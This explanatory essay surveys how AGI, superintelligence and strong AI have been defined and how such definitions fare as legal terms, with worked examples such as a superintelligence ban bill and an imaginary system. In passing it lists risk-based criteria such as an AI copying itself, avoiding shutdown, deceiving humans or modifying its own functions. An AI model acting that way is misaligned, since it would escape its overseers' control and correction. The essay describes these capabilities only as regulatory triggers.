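# AGI, Superintelligence and Strong AI: What the Terms Mean and Whether Law Can Use Them

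## What form-based definitions are and what a legal definition must do

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. Superintelligence means a system far beyond any human at nearly all of them. In philosophy, strong AI is the claim that a suitably programmed computer really has a mind, though people also use the term loosely to mean AGI. All three terms describe the kind of system an advanced AI would be, without specifying how engineers would build it or how it would affect the economy or public safety. Such definitions are form-based, and some writers call them form-centric or essence-based.

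For most of their history, these terms were used by philosophers and AI researchers, who could argue about the boundary without anyone having to settle it. Now lawmakers want to use them. On September 3, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligent AI. A bill in the United Kingdom has a similar aim, as Perrigo reported in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026). The American bill was unlikely to pass when its sponsors unveiled it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Whether or not it passes, a law like this has to define superintelligence clearly enough that a company can tell whether a planned system counts, an agency can check, and a court can decide whether to send someone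 to prison, for up to 20 years under the American bill.

Even the published accounts of the bill give two different definitions. The summary that Sanders's office released as *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* covers any system able to "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks". In the definition that Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* (2026) quotes, the system has to exceed human performance across "most domains". (Both versions also cover a system capable of disempowering humanity, however it compares with people otherwise.)

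A system that equals people at many things and beats them at few falls under the "match or exceed" wording but not under the other wording. The "match or exceed" wording is very close to what many people mean by AGI. OpenAI released its model Astra on the day of the announcement, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra could qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). If he was right, a ban with that wording would cover a product OpenAI has already released.

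### What a definition does in a statute

In *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (2019), the legal scholar Jonas Schuett explains that every regulation has a scope of application, which determines what it regulates, whom it binds, where it applies and from when. Legislatures usually define the "what", or material scope, in two steps. One provision states that the law applies to X, and another, often pages away, defines X. Schuett distinguishes the two provisions because he advises lawmakers to use a term in the first only if they can define it well in the second.

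In *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* (2023), a review of the field's vocabulary, Matthijs Maas adds that the definition limits an agency's power to implement and enforce the law. An official has no authority to act against a system outside the definition. So besides showing what the legislature had in mind, a definition determines who has obligations under the law.

A legal definition can delimit, extend or narrow the meaning of a word. A delimiting definition draws a boundary around a word that ordinary usage leaves open. S. 2938, an earlier Senate bill, does this for the word "advanced". According to an unofficial summary on Congress Docket, it defines an advanced AI system as one that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. An extending definition brings in things that the ordinary word would leave out. The one in the summary from Sanders's office covers systems that have not reached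 the forbidden level but that someone "can easily" modify to reach it. A narrowing definition expressly excludes something, as a clause exempting chess programs would. Many statutes mix these techniques. Where drafters leave a word undefined, courts in many countries fall back on its ordinary meaning, which may differ from what experts mean by it.

### Four families of definition

Maas collected 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI, including about twenty form-based definitions of AGI. He sorts the definitions into four families, according to the feature of the technology each is based on.

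Form-based definitions are the kind most people know. Some require a real mind, some require autonomy, some require generality, and some set a level of performance relative to humans. The best-known definition of superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest, combines generality with performance above the human level.

Development-based definitions describe how engineers would build the system. Maas distinguishes at least eleven routes, including simulating a human brain in software and scaling up existing methods. One example that matters a great deal for law defines a "frontier model" as a model trained with more than some amount of computation, such as 10²⁶ operations.

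Some definitions classify AI by its societal impact, regardless of its inner workings. One common definition of "transformative AI" is AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. A quantitative version defines it as software that raises the world economy's growth rate tenfold.

The remaining family of definitions, which Maas calls risk-based, defines systems by a critical capability, meaning a specific thing a system can do that people have reason to worry about. One such definition covers models that can copy themselves, accumulate resources and avoid being shut down in the real world. A system could meet that definition and still be very bad at unrelated tasks, such as poetry or plumbing.

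The computational threshold needs some explaining, since it turns up in statute after statute. A modern AI model consists of billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. To train it, a developer runs enormous amounts of text or other data through the model, measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones, and adjusts the parameters slightly, over and over. Each pass consists of multiplications and additions. Training compute is the total number of these operations, usually counted in FLOP (floating-point operations, that is, calculations on numbers with a fractional part). For the language models now in common use, a rule of thumb gives the total:

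training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

where a token is a word or piece of a word in the training data. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of text comes to 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. Note that this is a total, like the distance on a car's odometer. The speed of a computer, in operations per second, is a different quantity, and older laws used that one.

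The families classify definitions, so the same term can appear in more than one of them. People have defined "frontier model" by training compute, by comparison with the best models of the moment, and by dangerous abilities. AGI has both form-based definitions and economic ones, which Maas files under societal impact. A reader who knows only that a bill uses the word "AGI" or "frontier" therefore knows rather little about which systems it covers.

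A bill can also combine families of definitions. The Sanders bill takes its title and its central ban from a form-based term. It also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which are critical capabilities. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), they include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. The bill's temporary pause on advanced AI has a development-based trigger. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the pause applies to systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The 400-billion-parameter model above would fall under that pause but would not be an "advanced" system under S. 2938.

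### Building, studying, regulating

People want definitions of AI for different purposes, so I think most readers of Maas's lists will see why he declines to ask which of the 101 definitions is correct. He names three purposes. Researchers define AI to build it, and need a shared sense of their field's goal. Social scientists, economists and historians define it to study its effects. Legislators and regulators define it to regulate it, and need a term they can attach rules to.

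A definition can do one of these jobs very well and be useless for another. John McCarthy's account of human-level AI, which Maas reproduces, describes systems that can cope when the known facts are incomplete and nobody has settled in advance which facts matter. This is a serious research target because programs of his day could not do it, but an inspector could hardly apply it. The concept of transformative AI suits an economist who wants to compare AI with the steam engine without guessing which technical method will succeed. But she can often tell that a technology was transformative only after it has spread through the economy, and a licensing authority has to decide before then.

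The choice of definition also affects what people focus on, even when nobody intends it to. Maas cites Krafft and colleagues, who found that AI researchers favour definitions based on technical functions, while policymakers more often use ones based on human-like performance. They suggest that the human-like definitions may prime policymakers to think about future threats. Maas also cites Murdick and others, who found that the definition of "AI research" affects which measures analysts use to judge which country is ahead.

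### Six criteria and a proposed seventh

Schuett proposes six criteria for legal definitions used in regulation. He derives them from EU and American law and from good drafting practice. When he applies them to "AI", the term does poorly. The same criteria can be applied to "AGI" and "superintelligence".

A legal definition must not be over-inclusive: it should leave out cases that do not need regulating, given the law's purpose. Schuett's example is a definition of AI as any system that achieves goals in the world, which would cover a program that plays board games. In EU law, this criterion rests on the principle of proportionality, under which a measure may go no further than its objective requires. A definition must also not be under-inclusive, missing cases that the law exists to deal with. The same goal-based definition arguably misses a self-driving car that cannot reliably recognise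 pedestrians, because the car fails at its goal, yet such a car is exactly what one would want to regulate. A definition can therefore have both faults, and fixing one often worsens the other. Of the two wordings of the superintelligence ban, the one covering systems that exceed humans across "most domains" is less likely to outlaw existing products than the one covering systems that match humans across "a broad range", but it is more likely to miss a dangerous system with a narrower set of skills.

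A definition is precise if one can determine clearly whether a given case falls under it. "Exceeds human performance across most domains" is imprecise because nobody can apply it without a list of domains and a decision about which humans to compare. Schuett likewise doubts that anyone can define AGI's generality precisely enough for law. A definition should also be understandable. At least in principle, people without expert knowledge should be able to apply it, and it should follow the natural use of language. "Superintelligence" could fail this requirement. According to Common Dreams, President Trump announced in September 2026 that American government documents would say "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". If that usage spreads, an ordinary reader could take a ban on superintelligence for a ban on all AI.

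These demands are legal as well as stylistic. EU law requires that people be able to know their obligations. In the United States, the vagueness doctrine makes a law unconstitutional if people of ordinary intelligence have to guess at its meaning. American courts apply the doctrine most strictly to criminal statutes, so a 20-year sentence raises the standard the definition has to meet.

Schuett's other two criteria come from good legislative practice. A practicable definition lets officials and courts decide a case with little effort, using information they would normally have. The Turing test, in which a machine passes if a human judge cannot tell its written conversation from a person's, fails this criterion because a court cannot stage one every time a party disputes whether a product is AI. A flexible definition still works after the technology changes. Broad definitions of AI meet this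 criterion well, and some have lasted for decades. A statute that named one particular training method might become outdated once developers switched to another.

Maas records a further proposal, which he calls ex ante clarity. One should be able to tell whether a model will fall under the definition before it is deployed, and ideally before it is built. Training compute meets this standard well, because developers have to budget for it. Superiority to humans across most domains meets it poorly, because people discover it, if at all, when they test the finished system. This is awkward for a law that regulates deployment and worse for one that bans development, since a developer may already have committed the offence by the time it has a clear answer.

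One objection is that the whole list asks too much, since laws are full of imprecise words such as "reasonable" and courts manage. Schuett replies first that some terms are vaguer than others, and "AI" is among the vaguest. His second reply is that judges defining the term case by case would have to meet the same criteria, so leaving it to them changes only who has to solve the problem. This second reply seems to me to underrate courts a little. A court can refine a standard over many cases with real facts in front of it, which a legislature cannot do, and Schuett allows that lawyers from common-law countries will be more comfortable with this approach than he is. But case-by-case refinement works less well for a technology where the first case might be the catastrophe that the law was meant to prevent.

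He also concedes that his grading is subjective and the list probably incomplete. The criteria also conflict, which is a bigger problem for a drafter. The clearest conflict is between precision and understandability. "More than 10²⁵ operations" is about as precise as statutory language gets, but hardly anyone outside the industry can picture what it covers. "Smarter than any human" is easy to understand but imprecise. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?* (2023), a guide for people who brief policymakers on AI risk, notes that defining frontier models by FLOP is more specific but may be harder for a non-technical audience to follow. Precision also conflicts with flexibility, as the history of technology law shows.

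### When the wording and the purpose come apart

Legislators usually regulate a proxy for the thing they care about. For example, they regulate computers above a certain speed to keep military computing power from an adversary. Maas calls it governance misspecification when the proxy does not match the law's purpose, either because the drafters misunderstood the technology or because the technology later changed. The law then becomes less effective or even works against its purpose.

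Maas recounts that American export controls in the 1990s defined a "high-performance computer" by an initial threshold of 195 MTOPS, or million theoretical operations per second. This is a measure of speed, whereas today's AI bills use totals. The definition was precise and practicable, but the threshold did not rise automatically with Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. At one doubling every two years, that number grows 32-fold in a decade, so a threshold that only rare machines meet in the first year can cover ordinary ones by the last. The government had to update the threshold six times within ten years. Even so, the definition became over-inclusive for exporters, and the controls became less and less able to keep adversaries from getting the computing power they needed. Maas adds that the controls may have damaged national security by holding back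 the American computer industry.

A drafter can plan for this drift. According to Congress Docket, S. 2938 allows the Secretary of Energy to replace the 10²⁶ figure with a different definition of an advanced system by making a rule, if Congress approves it. The history of export controls suggests that such a mechanism is necessary but may not be enough. Updating the number helps only while the quantity it measures is still related to the danger, and Maas warns that training compute may not reliably correspond to the capabilities that worry people.

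The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 went wrong in another way. Its drafters wanted to keep weapons of mass destruction out of space, but the wording they chose covered only one way of putting them there. It forbade states to place such weapons "in orbit" around the Earth. The Soviet Union developed a fractional orbital bombardment system, which would send a nuclear warhead into space along an orbital path and bring it down on its target before it completed a full circuit. On a strict reading, the warhead was never in orbit.

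A form-based definition could fail like that if, for example, the law banned systems that exceed humans in most domains and a developer built one that exceeded them in only a few but did as much harm. The sponsors of the superintelligence ban seem to have anticipated this, since their alternative test covers any system with "sufficient capabilities" to destroy or disempower humanity. That test writes the law's purpose into the definition instead of using a proxy, so a developer cannot get around it by building a different kind of system. But nobody can apply it with confidence to an actual model, least of all before training begins.

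## What strong AI, AGI and superintelligence have meant

Nobody coined "strong AI", "AGI" or "superintelligence" for use in law. A philosopher introduced the term "strong AI" to argue against the idea. The earliest known use of "AGI" is in a paper about arms races, and the idea of superintelligence goes back to a statistician who wondered what would follow if machines could design better machines. Later writers adopted the terms for their own purposes and changed the definitions, often without saying so, and lawmakers have inherited these altered definitions.

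### Strong AI

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, distinguished two views of how computers relate to the mind. Under weak AI, the computer is a powerful tool for studying the mind. For example, writing a program requires a psychologist to state a hypothesis precisely. Searle did not object to this view. Under strong AI, a computer with the right program "really is a mind". It literally understands things, and its program also explains how people understand them.

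His main example was a program that Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale had written to answer questions about short stories. Suppose a man in a restaurant gets a hamburger burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. The story leaves out whether he ate the hamburger, but Schank's program could use stored information about restaurants to answer no, as a person would. Supporters of strong AI held that the machine had understood the story.

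Searle replied with a thought experiment that philosophers now call the Chinese room. He imagines himself locked in a room, unable to read Chinese. People outside give him batches of Chinese writing, along with rules in English for matching symbols in one batch to symbols in another by shape alone, and for handing certain symbols back. Unknown to him, one batch is a story, another is a set of questions about it, and the symbols he returns are the answers. In time he gets so good at following the rules that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's. He does everything a computer does when it runs such a program, yet he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle concludes that running a program is never enough by itself for understanding.

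Searle's colleagues at Berkeley replied that the man is only one part of a larger system, which also includes the rulebook and the scratch paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the entire system, and he still wouldn't know that the story was about hamburgers. A defender of the reply can still say that the man now has a second system inside him, which understands Chinese although he doesn't. Searle thinks the only reason to believe in this second system is that the answers are right, and the two sides disagree about whether right answers are enough to show understanding.

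Strong AI in this sense is about whether a system understands, not how capable it is. Schank's program could do very little besides answer questions about simple stories, yet supporters of strong AI credited it with understanding. On Searle's argument, even a program that outperformed every living scientist would understand nothing. An inspector could never settle the matter from a system's behaviour alone, because the man in the room gives the same answers as a native speaker.

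Other writers use "strong AI" without making any claim about whether machines have minds. One definition that Maas collects in *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* combines human-level AI and superintelligence. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Marine Corps University, uses strong AI, AGI and superintelligence as names for the same thing, which it defines as an intellect that greatly exceeds human abilities in all relevant domains. "Strong AI" can therefore refer to a thesis in the philosophy of mind or to the machines in an imagined war. Maas notes that the term has fallen somewhat out of favour as attention has moved to AGI.

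### Human-level AI and AGI

Many AI researchers wanted a name for a level of ability, such as "human-level AI", and were content to leave questions about the mind to philosophers. McCarthy's definition of human-level AI set a research goal but offered no usable test. Nils Nilsson, another AI pioneer, proposed a more practical test, which he called the employment test. He reasoned that a machine with true human-level intelligence should be able to do many of the things people do, including their paid jobs. To pass, AI programs must have at least the potential to completely automate economically important jobs. The test appeals to people who want to measure progress because they can count jobs.

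Another definition in Maas's list distinguishes AI that can reproduce what a human does, however slowly or expensively, from AI that can replace a human because it is as cheap and works in the same situations. A system that did an accountant's work for $10,000 an hour would be human-level only in the first sense, because it would be too expensive for an employer to use in place of an accountant.

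The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in Mark Gubrud's 1997 paper *Nanotechnology and International Security*, written for a conference on molecular nanotechnology, the hoped-for technology of building things molecule by molecule. Gubrud worried that weapons factories that ran without people could upset the balance of power. Nuclear weapons had led to a stalemate, he argued, but fully automated production would let a country multiply its arsenal quickly and cheaply. Two roughly equal rivals would each feel pressure to start building up first. Once large forces stood close to each other at sea and in space, whoever struck first would have the advantage.

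Gubrud's definition fitted that worry. By advanced AGI he meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and could replace human intelligence in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations. The term AGI therefore had a policy purpose from the start, even if AI researchers later forgot it. *Nanotechnology and International Security* also proposes international arms control with verification, though Gubrud doubted that states would show enough restraint to sustain it.

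Around 2002, two AI researchers, Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg, revived and popularised the term AGI. (Legg later co-founded DeepMind, now Google's main AI laboratory.) Most of the field was then working on separate problems such as speech recognition, and "general" distinguished AGI from these specialised programs. One definition in Maas's list still draws this contrast: AI that is not specialised and "can learn to perform as broad a range of tasks as a human".

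Other definitions leave out learning and focus on results, such as performance at or above the human level "across a wide range of cognitive tasks". One also requires resourcefulness and reliability comparable to a human's, which rules out a brilliant system that makes absurd mistakes one time in ten. Another defines AGI as an agent whose picture of the world is vastly more accurate than a person's in the domains that matter for competition over resources, a concern similar to Gubrud's.

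Definitions of AGI have not become less varied since governments took up the subject. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, compares eight definitions used by forecasters and companies. Someone who promises "AGI by 2030" could mean any of them. Several belong to the form-based family. One of these covers systems as versatile and proficient as a well-educated adult, and another covers systems that match or exceed the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. Other definitions are based on a particular capability, such as automating nearly all of AI research, or on an economic transformation as large as the industrial revolution.

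### Superintelligence

In 1965, I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on codebreaking during the war, defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good expected this "intelligence explosion" to leave human intelligence far behind.

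The definition is much broader than the argument requires. A machine might start an intelligence explosion if it were superior only at designing machines, and would not start one without that ability, even if it were superior at everything else. Anyone who fears an explosion therefore has a reason to watch that ability, whatever else the machine can do.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote the definitions of "superintelligence" that most people now cite. In the late 1990s he described an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in almost every area, from social skills and general wisdom to creative work in science. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines it as any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance "in virtually all domains of interest". The later wording is easier to remember but less specific. It no longer mentions the best brains, so it is unclear which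 humans he means, and it doesn't specify whose interest decides which domains count.

Bostrom chose the word "intellect" to leave open whether a superintelligence would run on one computer, many networked computers or living brain tissue, and whether it would be conscious. A superintelligence therefore need not be strong AI in Searle's sense. Bostrom did not count companies or the scientific community as superintelligences because they are worse than a single person at many tasks, such as holding a conversation, even though they can do things that no individual can.

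Other writers define superintelligence by comparison with AGI or with people in general. Maas lists AI that is "dramatically more capable than even AGI" and AI that might exceed us by as much as we exceed insects. If superintelligence means AI much more capable than AGI, every uncertainty about AGI also applies to superintelligence.

The physicist Anthony Aguirre defines a series of grades of AI in Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?*. A "human-competitive" general-purpose system performs tasks at the level of an average human. An "expert-competitive" system performs most tasks at the level of a human expert, with limited autonomy. Full AGI performs roughly all human intellectual tasks at or above expert level, without help, and also learns efficiently. Superintelligence outperforms the collective expertise of humanity. Aguirre points out that full AGI requires intelligence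 that no human has, but that a large group of top experts would have if they could be combined into a single mind.

Aguirre's full AGI, a system at least as good as the best expert in every field, is close to Bostrom's early definition of superintelligence, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains". Two people who agree about what a system can do could therefore disagree about whether to call it AGI or superintelligence.

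### Where the definitions differ

Nearly all the AGI definitions in Maas's list combine generality with a human benchmark. Only two use the word "autonomous", and hardly any address whether the system has a mind. The shared elements are hard to apply to a real system because they leave several choices unstated.

Definitions of AGI differ in which humans they use for comparison. Aguirre thinks there is no such thing as "human level", since people differ so much in their ability to do any kind of mental work. For example, a system that drafts contracts better than 60 percent of practising lawyers is far better than the average adult, slightly better than a typical lawyer and well short of the best. The definitions that Sarma and colleagues compare use typical workers, well-educated adults or top professionals, while Aguirre's definition of full AGI effectively uses all the top professionals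 together.

The number of tasks a system has to master matters just as much. The usual phrases are "a wide range", "most", "almost all" and "any". They would all give roughly the same answer if a system's abilities were even, but the abilities of AI systems are very uneven, which people in the field call jaggedness. Aguirre gives the example of systems that are far better than people at rapid arithmetic and worse at some abstract reasoning. Suppose a system beat skilled people at 97 of 100 tasks. It would satisfy "most" and fail "any", and under "almost all" somebody would have to decide whether three failures are too many. One definition in Maas's list avoids this decision by giving AGI two senses, a weaker one for satisfactory performance on a broad range of tasks and a stronger one for all the tasks a human can perform.

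Many definitions restrict the tasks to cognitive or intellectual ones. Others speak of "essentially anything a human can do", which, read literally, includes fixing a roof. The restriction is difficult to apply to surgeons or electricians, whose judgement is hard to separate from their manual skill. Aguirre's rule of thumb is that full AGI could do any job that people do mainly by computer or over the phone. This is workable, but it leaves out many of the jobs people do.

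Definitions of AGI also differ on whether a system must be able to do a task or be able to learn it. New employees are rarely much use on the first day, but employers hire them because they will improve. A language model with a fixed memory starts with enormous knowledge but may be no better at the job after a year. If AGI means human-level performance, the model may qualify and the promising beginner would not. The reverse is true if AGI means being able to "understand or learn any intellectual task" that a human can.

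It is also unclear what counts as one system. Maas includes the concept of comprehensive AI services, in which many specialised AI services, some of which develop new services, together cover practically everything. No single service is general, but a customer with access to all of them would notice little difference from using a general system. Whether this arrangement qualifies as AGI under most definitions depends on whether "a system" can be a collection. This matters in practice because a company could split a product into parts for commercial or legal reasons.

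Definitions also differ on whether a capability counts once it exists or only once people use it. Nilsson required only the potential to automate jobs. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages: a system with a given capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it; people widely use it; and it measurably changes the economy or the balance of power. The intervals between stages can be long. Productivity gains across whole sectors came two to four decades after American factories adopted electricity. Software can spread much faster, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, so the old intervals may not be a good guide. Still, a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

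Autonomy causes trouble partly because the word can mean either working for a long time without help, as a trusted employee does, or choosing one's own goals. One definition in Maas's list is about choosing goals, since it describes an autonomous AGI as acting on a directive it has determined internally. Aguirre's full AGI, which could run a company without oversight, is mostly about working without help. Sarma and colleagues point out that a system could do most valuable mental work, and so qualify as AGI on economic grounds, without the independent pursuit of goals that worries safety researchers.

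### OpenAI's "economically valuable work"

OpenAI's Charter, a statement of principles published in 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is probably the best known in the industry, and it doesn't fit neatly into any one family of definitions.

In OpenAI's definition, "highly autonomous" describes the kind of system, and "outperform humans" sets a level of ability relative to people. Both belong to the form-based family. "Economically valuable work" depends on something outside the system, namely what people will pay for. But the definition is only partly about impact, because a system could meet it in a laboratory before anyone had lost a job to it, whereas "transformative AI" requires the economy to change.

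Because of this mixture, whether a system counts as AGI can change even if the system doesn't. Suppose all the work in an economy is worth 100 units, and a system outperforms people at desk work worth 55. That is more than half, so the system qualifies. Companies then adopt it, and competition halves the price of the work it does. That work is now worth 27.5 units out of a total of 72.5, or about 38 percent, so the same system no longer outperforms humans at most economically valuable work and no longer counts as AGI.

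One could prevent this by fixing prices in a base year, as economists do when they adjust for inflation. One would also have to decide whether "most" refers to the value of the work, the number of hours or the number of occupations. Sarma and colleagues note that it is unclear which tasks count and what "most" means, but adopt a similar definition for their own report. It covers systems that do most economically valuable work "at or above human level", so matching people is enough, whereas OpenAI's wording requires outperforming them. RAND's main definition also leaves out OpenAI's phrase "highly autonomous".

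### One system under five definitions

Applying different definitions to the same system shows how much these choices matter. Lark is an imaginary system with no body. It writes software and proves theorems as well as the best human experts. At most other desk work it is about as good as a typical professional, if the task takes no more than a day and the instructions are complete. It can work through such a task without help, but it doesn't learn on the job. After a month in an office, it handles the firm's own filing system no better than on the first day.

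| Definition of AGI or human-level AI | Does Lark qualify? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Human performance or better across a wide range of cognitive tasks (from *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*) | Yes | Desk work is a wide range, and learning and physical work don't matter |
| Able to understand or learn any intellectual task that a human can (same list) | No | People pick up skills at work that Lark cannot |
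| Nilsson's employment test | For some jobs | Lark could take over short programming contracts, but not posts that depend on experience |
| OpenAI's Charter | Probably not | Lark only equals people at most desk work, and physical work counts too |
| Full AGI in Keep the Future Human | No | Outside software and mathematics, Lark is below expert level, and it learns poorly |

Different improvements would also change different verdicts. If engineers gave Lark a good memory, so that it learned as well as a person does, it would meet the definition based on learning and pass the employment test for many more jobs. It still wouldn't be full AGI until it reached expert level in other fields. A robot body wouldn't affect whether Lark met the definitions limited to cognitive tasks, but it could matter a good deal under OpenAI's. If Lark is only a program running on a computer, Searle would deny that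 it understands anything, however much it improves, so it wouldn't be strong AI in his sense.

Lark is not a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. But the definition in the first row of the table is almost the same as the wording in the summary of the Sanders bill, "match or exceed" across "a broad range of domains or tasks". Lark could therefore be a banned superintelligence under the summary's wording while falling short of AGI under OpenAI's definition.

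### How much the wording changes the answer

In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a group that studies expectations about AI, asked AI researchers when machines would reach certain milestones. One was high-level machine intelligence, defined as the point when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Another was the full automation of labour, when machines can do the same for every occupation. The median estimate for a 50 percent chance was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for full automation.

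The two milestones are 69 years apart, though they ought to be close together. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. At one point in their report, Sarma and colleagues treat the gap as an effect of framing. Perhaps "task" makes people think of a bounded exercise, and "occupation" makes them think of a nurse or a judge. In their summary, they suggest instead that full automation is later because it requires economic deployment as well as capability. That explanation fits the survey less well, because the questionnaire instructed respondents to think about feasibility, not adoption, for both milestones.

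Under both wordings, the median date was earlier than in the previous year's survey, by 13 years for high-level machine intelligence (from 2060) and by 48 years for full automation (from 2164). This suggests that such surveys can show whether researchers' expectations are shifting, even if the particular year is unreliable. According to Sarma and colleagues, asking the question differently can move estimates by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same.

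The label "high-level machine intelligence" has had more than one definition. In an earlier survey, Vincent Müller and Bostrom used it for a machine that could do most human jobs at least as well as an ordinary person, a much lower bar than doing every task better and more cheaply. In one passage, Sarma and colleagues attach the older definition to the newer survey's results. A policymaker who read only that passage would think that researchers expected something much more modest by 2047 than they did. Language models drafted most of the prose in Sarma and colleagues' report, and RAND's researchers checked and revised it.

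Forecasting websites need stricter criteria, because somebody eventually has to declare each question resolved and other people have to be able to check that decision. On Metaculus, where thousands of people predict events and are scored for accuracy, two well-known questions ask when AGI will arrive. In July 2026, the community forecast was August 2028 for a "weakly general" AI system and October 2032 for the first general AI system, which has more demanding criteria, including a robotics requirement. The forasts were therefore about four years apart because of different criteria, even though both questions are about "general" AI. Sarma and colleagues think that the need for checkable criteria probably makes forecasts on such sites earlier than those in surveys, because a narrow target is easier to reach than a broad concept of AGI. A legislature that wants a checkable definition would also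 be under pressure to narrow it, and might end up with a law that applies to something less than it had in mind.

It is harder to show whether any of this affects decisions, but RAND has some evidence from wargames, which Sarma and colleagues date to 2024. Girven, writing for RAND, describes them as two-hour tabletop exercises for policymakers, researchers and people from industry. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on a scenario in which participants first hear from American intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within twelve months. Then a leading American AI company asks for government support because its system has crossed a performance threshold that the company claims represents AGI. Someone plays the National Security Advisor, and the participants have to agree on advice for the President.

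Over six runs, participants' advice depended on how much time they thought they had to respond, which depended on how each of them defined AGI. Those who thought AGI would give a lasting advantage to whoever reached it first recommended a more aggressive response, which would have bypassed the government's normal procedures. Those who emphasised safety risks were more willing to give up some of America's lead for an understanding with China.

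This doesn't show that the definitions caused the advice, because Predd and colleagues didn't assign definitions to participants at random. Someone who already feared losing a race with China may have been drawn to a definition of AGI that made the race look urgent. It does show that people can sit at one table for two hours, use the same word and recommend different things partly because they mean different things by it. The participants also had the more immediate difficulty of judging whether to believe the company that wanted the money when it said the threshold had been crossed.

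## How AI companies and governments use the terms

AI companies write "AGI" into their missions to tell employees and investors what they are working towards. A president who renames a technology "Super Intelligence" wants people to think better of it. Neither purpose requires a definition precise enough for a statute, so the terms have spread through mission statements, recruitment drives, executive orders and diplomatic announcements without anyone having to agree on what they cover.

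### OpenAI's mission and its promise to help a rival

In its Charter, OpenAI states its mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. It defines AGI by economically valuable work in an aside within that sentence. OpenAI says it would also consider the mission fulfilled if its work helped others achieve the same outcome.

OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any other "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. Its stated concern was that the last stage of AGI development might become a race without time for adequate safety precautions. If two laboratories each expect to finish within months, each has a reason to cut its testing short, because the one that pauses may lose. If one stops competing and helps the other, the remaining project can take more time, at least if no third laboratory is close behind.

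OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", according to the Charter text reproduced in *mission culture values*. The promise therefore depends on a forecast about AGI and could apply well before anyone had built a qualifying system. But if a rival believed it had a 60 percent chance of automating most desk work within two years, OpenAI could reply that most desk work is not most economically valuable work, that the real chance is 40 percent, or that OpenAI itself is closer. Any of these replies would be enough for OpenAI to keep competing, and the Charter names no outsider who could overrule it. The Charter also contains a reason to compete in the meantime, since OpenAI says there that it must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to address AGI's impact on society effectively.

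In April 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published a new set of principles. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes them as more personal and more political than the Charter, with more attention to present problems alongside fears of a future AGI. ChatAI's *OpenAI Rewrites Its Founding Principles for the First Time in Eight Years* counts twelve mentions of AGI in the Charter and two in the new document. Word counts are a crude measure of a company's priorities, and the more important change is that, according to ChatAI, the new principles omit the Charter's promise to assist a rival. It is unclear whether OpenAI has withdrawn that promise, because the Charter was still on its website in June 2026.

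For years, OpenAI's website advised investors to view money put into its for-profit arm in the spirit of a donation, since it was hard to know what role money would play after AGI. Under OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on whether AGI had arrived.

### What other companies call their goal

Researchers at Google DeepMind use AGI as a scale. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) grades systems by how well they do a wide range of non-physical tasks. An "emerging" AGI is as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better, a "competent" one is at least as good as the median skilled adult, and a superintelligence, the top grade, outperforms everyone. The paper puts ChatGPT in the "emerging" grade. Google DeepMind's 2025 paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*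 plans for a much higher grade, systems that match the 99th percentile of skilled adults.

With a scale like this, one person at a company can say that AGI exists while a colleague says it is years away. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, told Time in 2025 that AGI could be five to ten years off, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technology. He evidently meant a higher grade than the one his colleagues had already given ChatGPT. This causes researchers little trouble if they name the grade, but a journalist or legislator who leaves it out loses most of the information.

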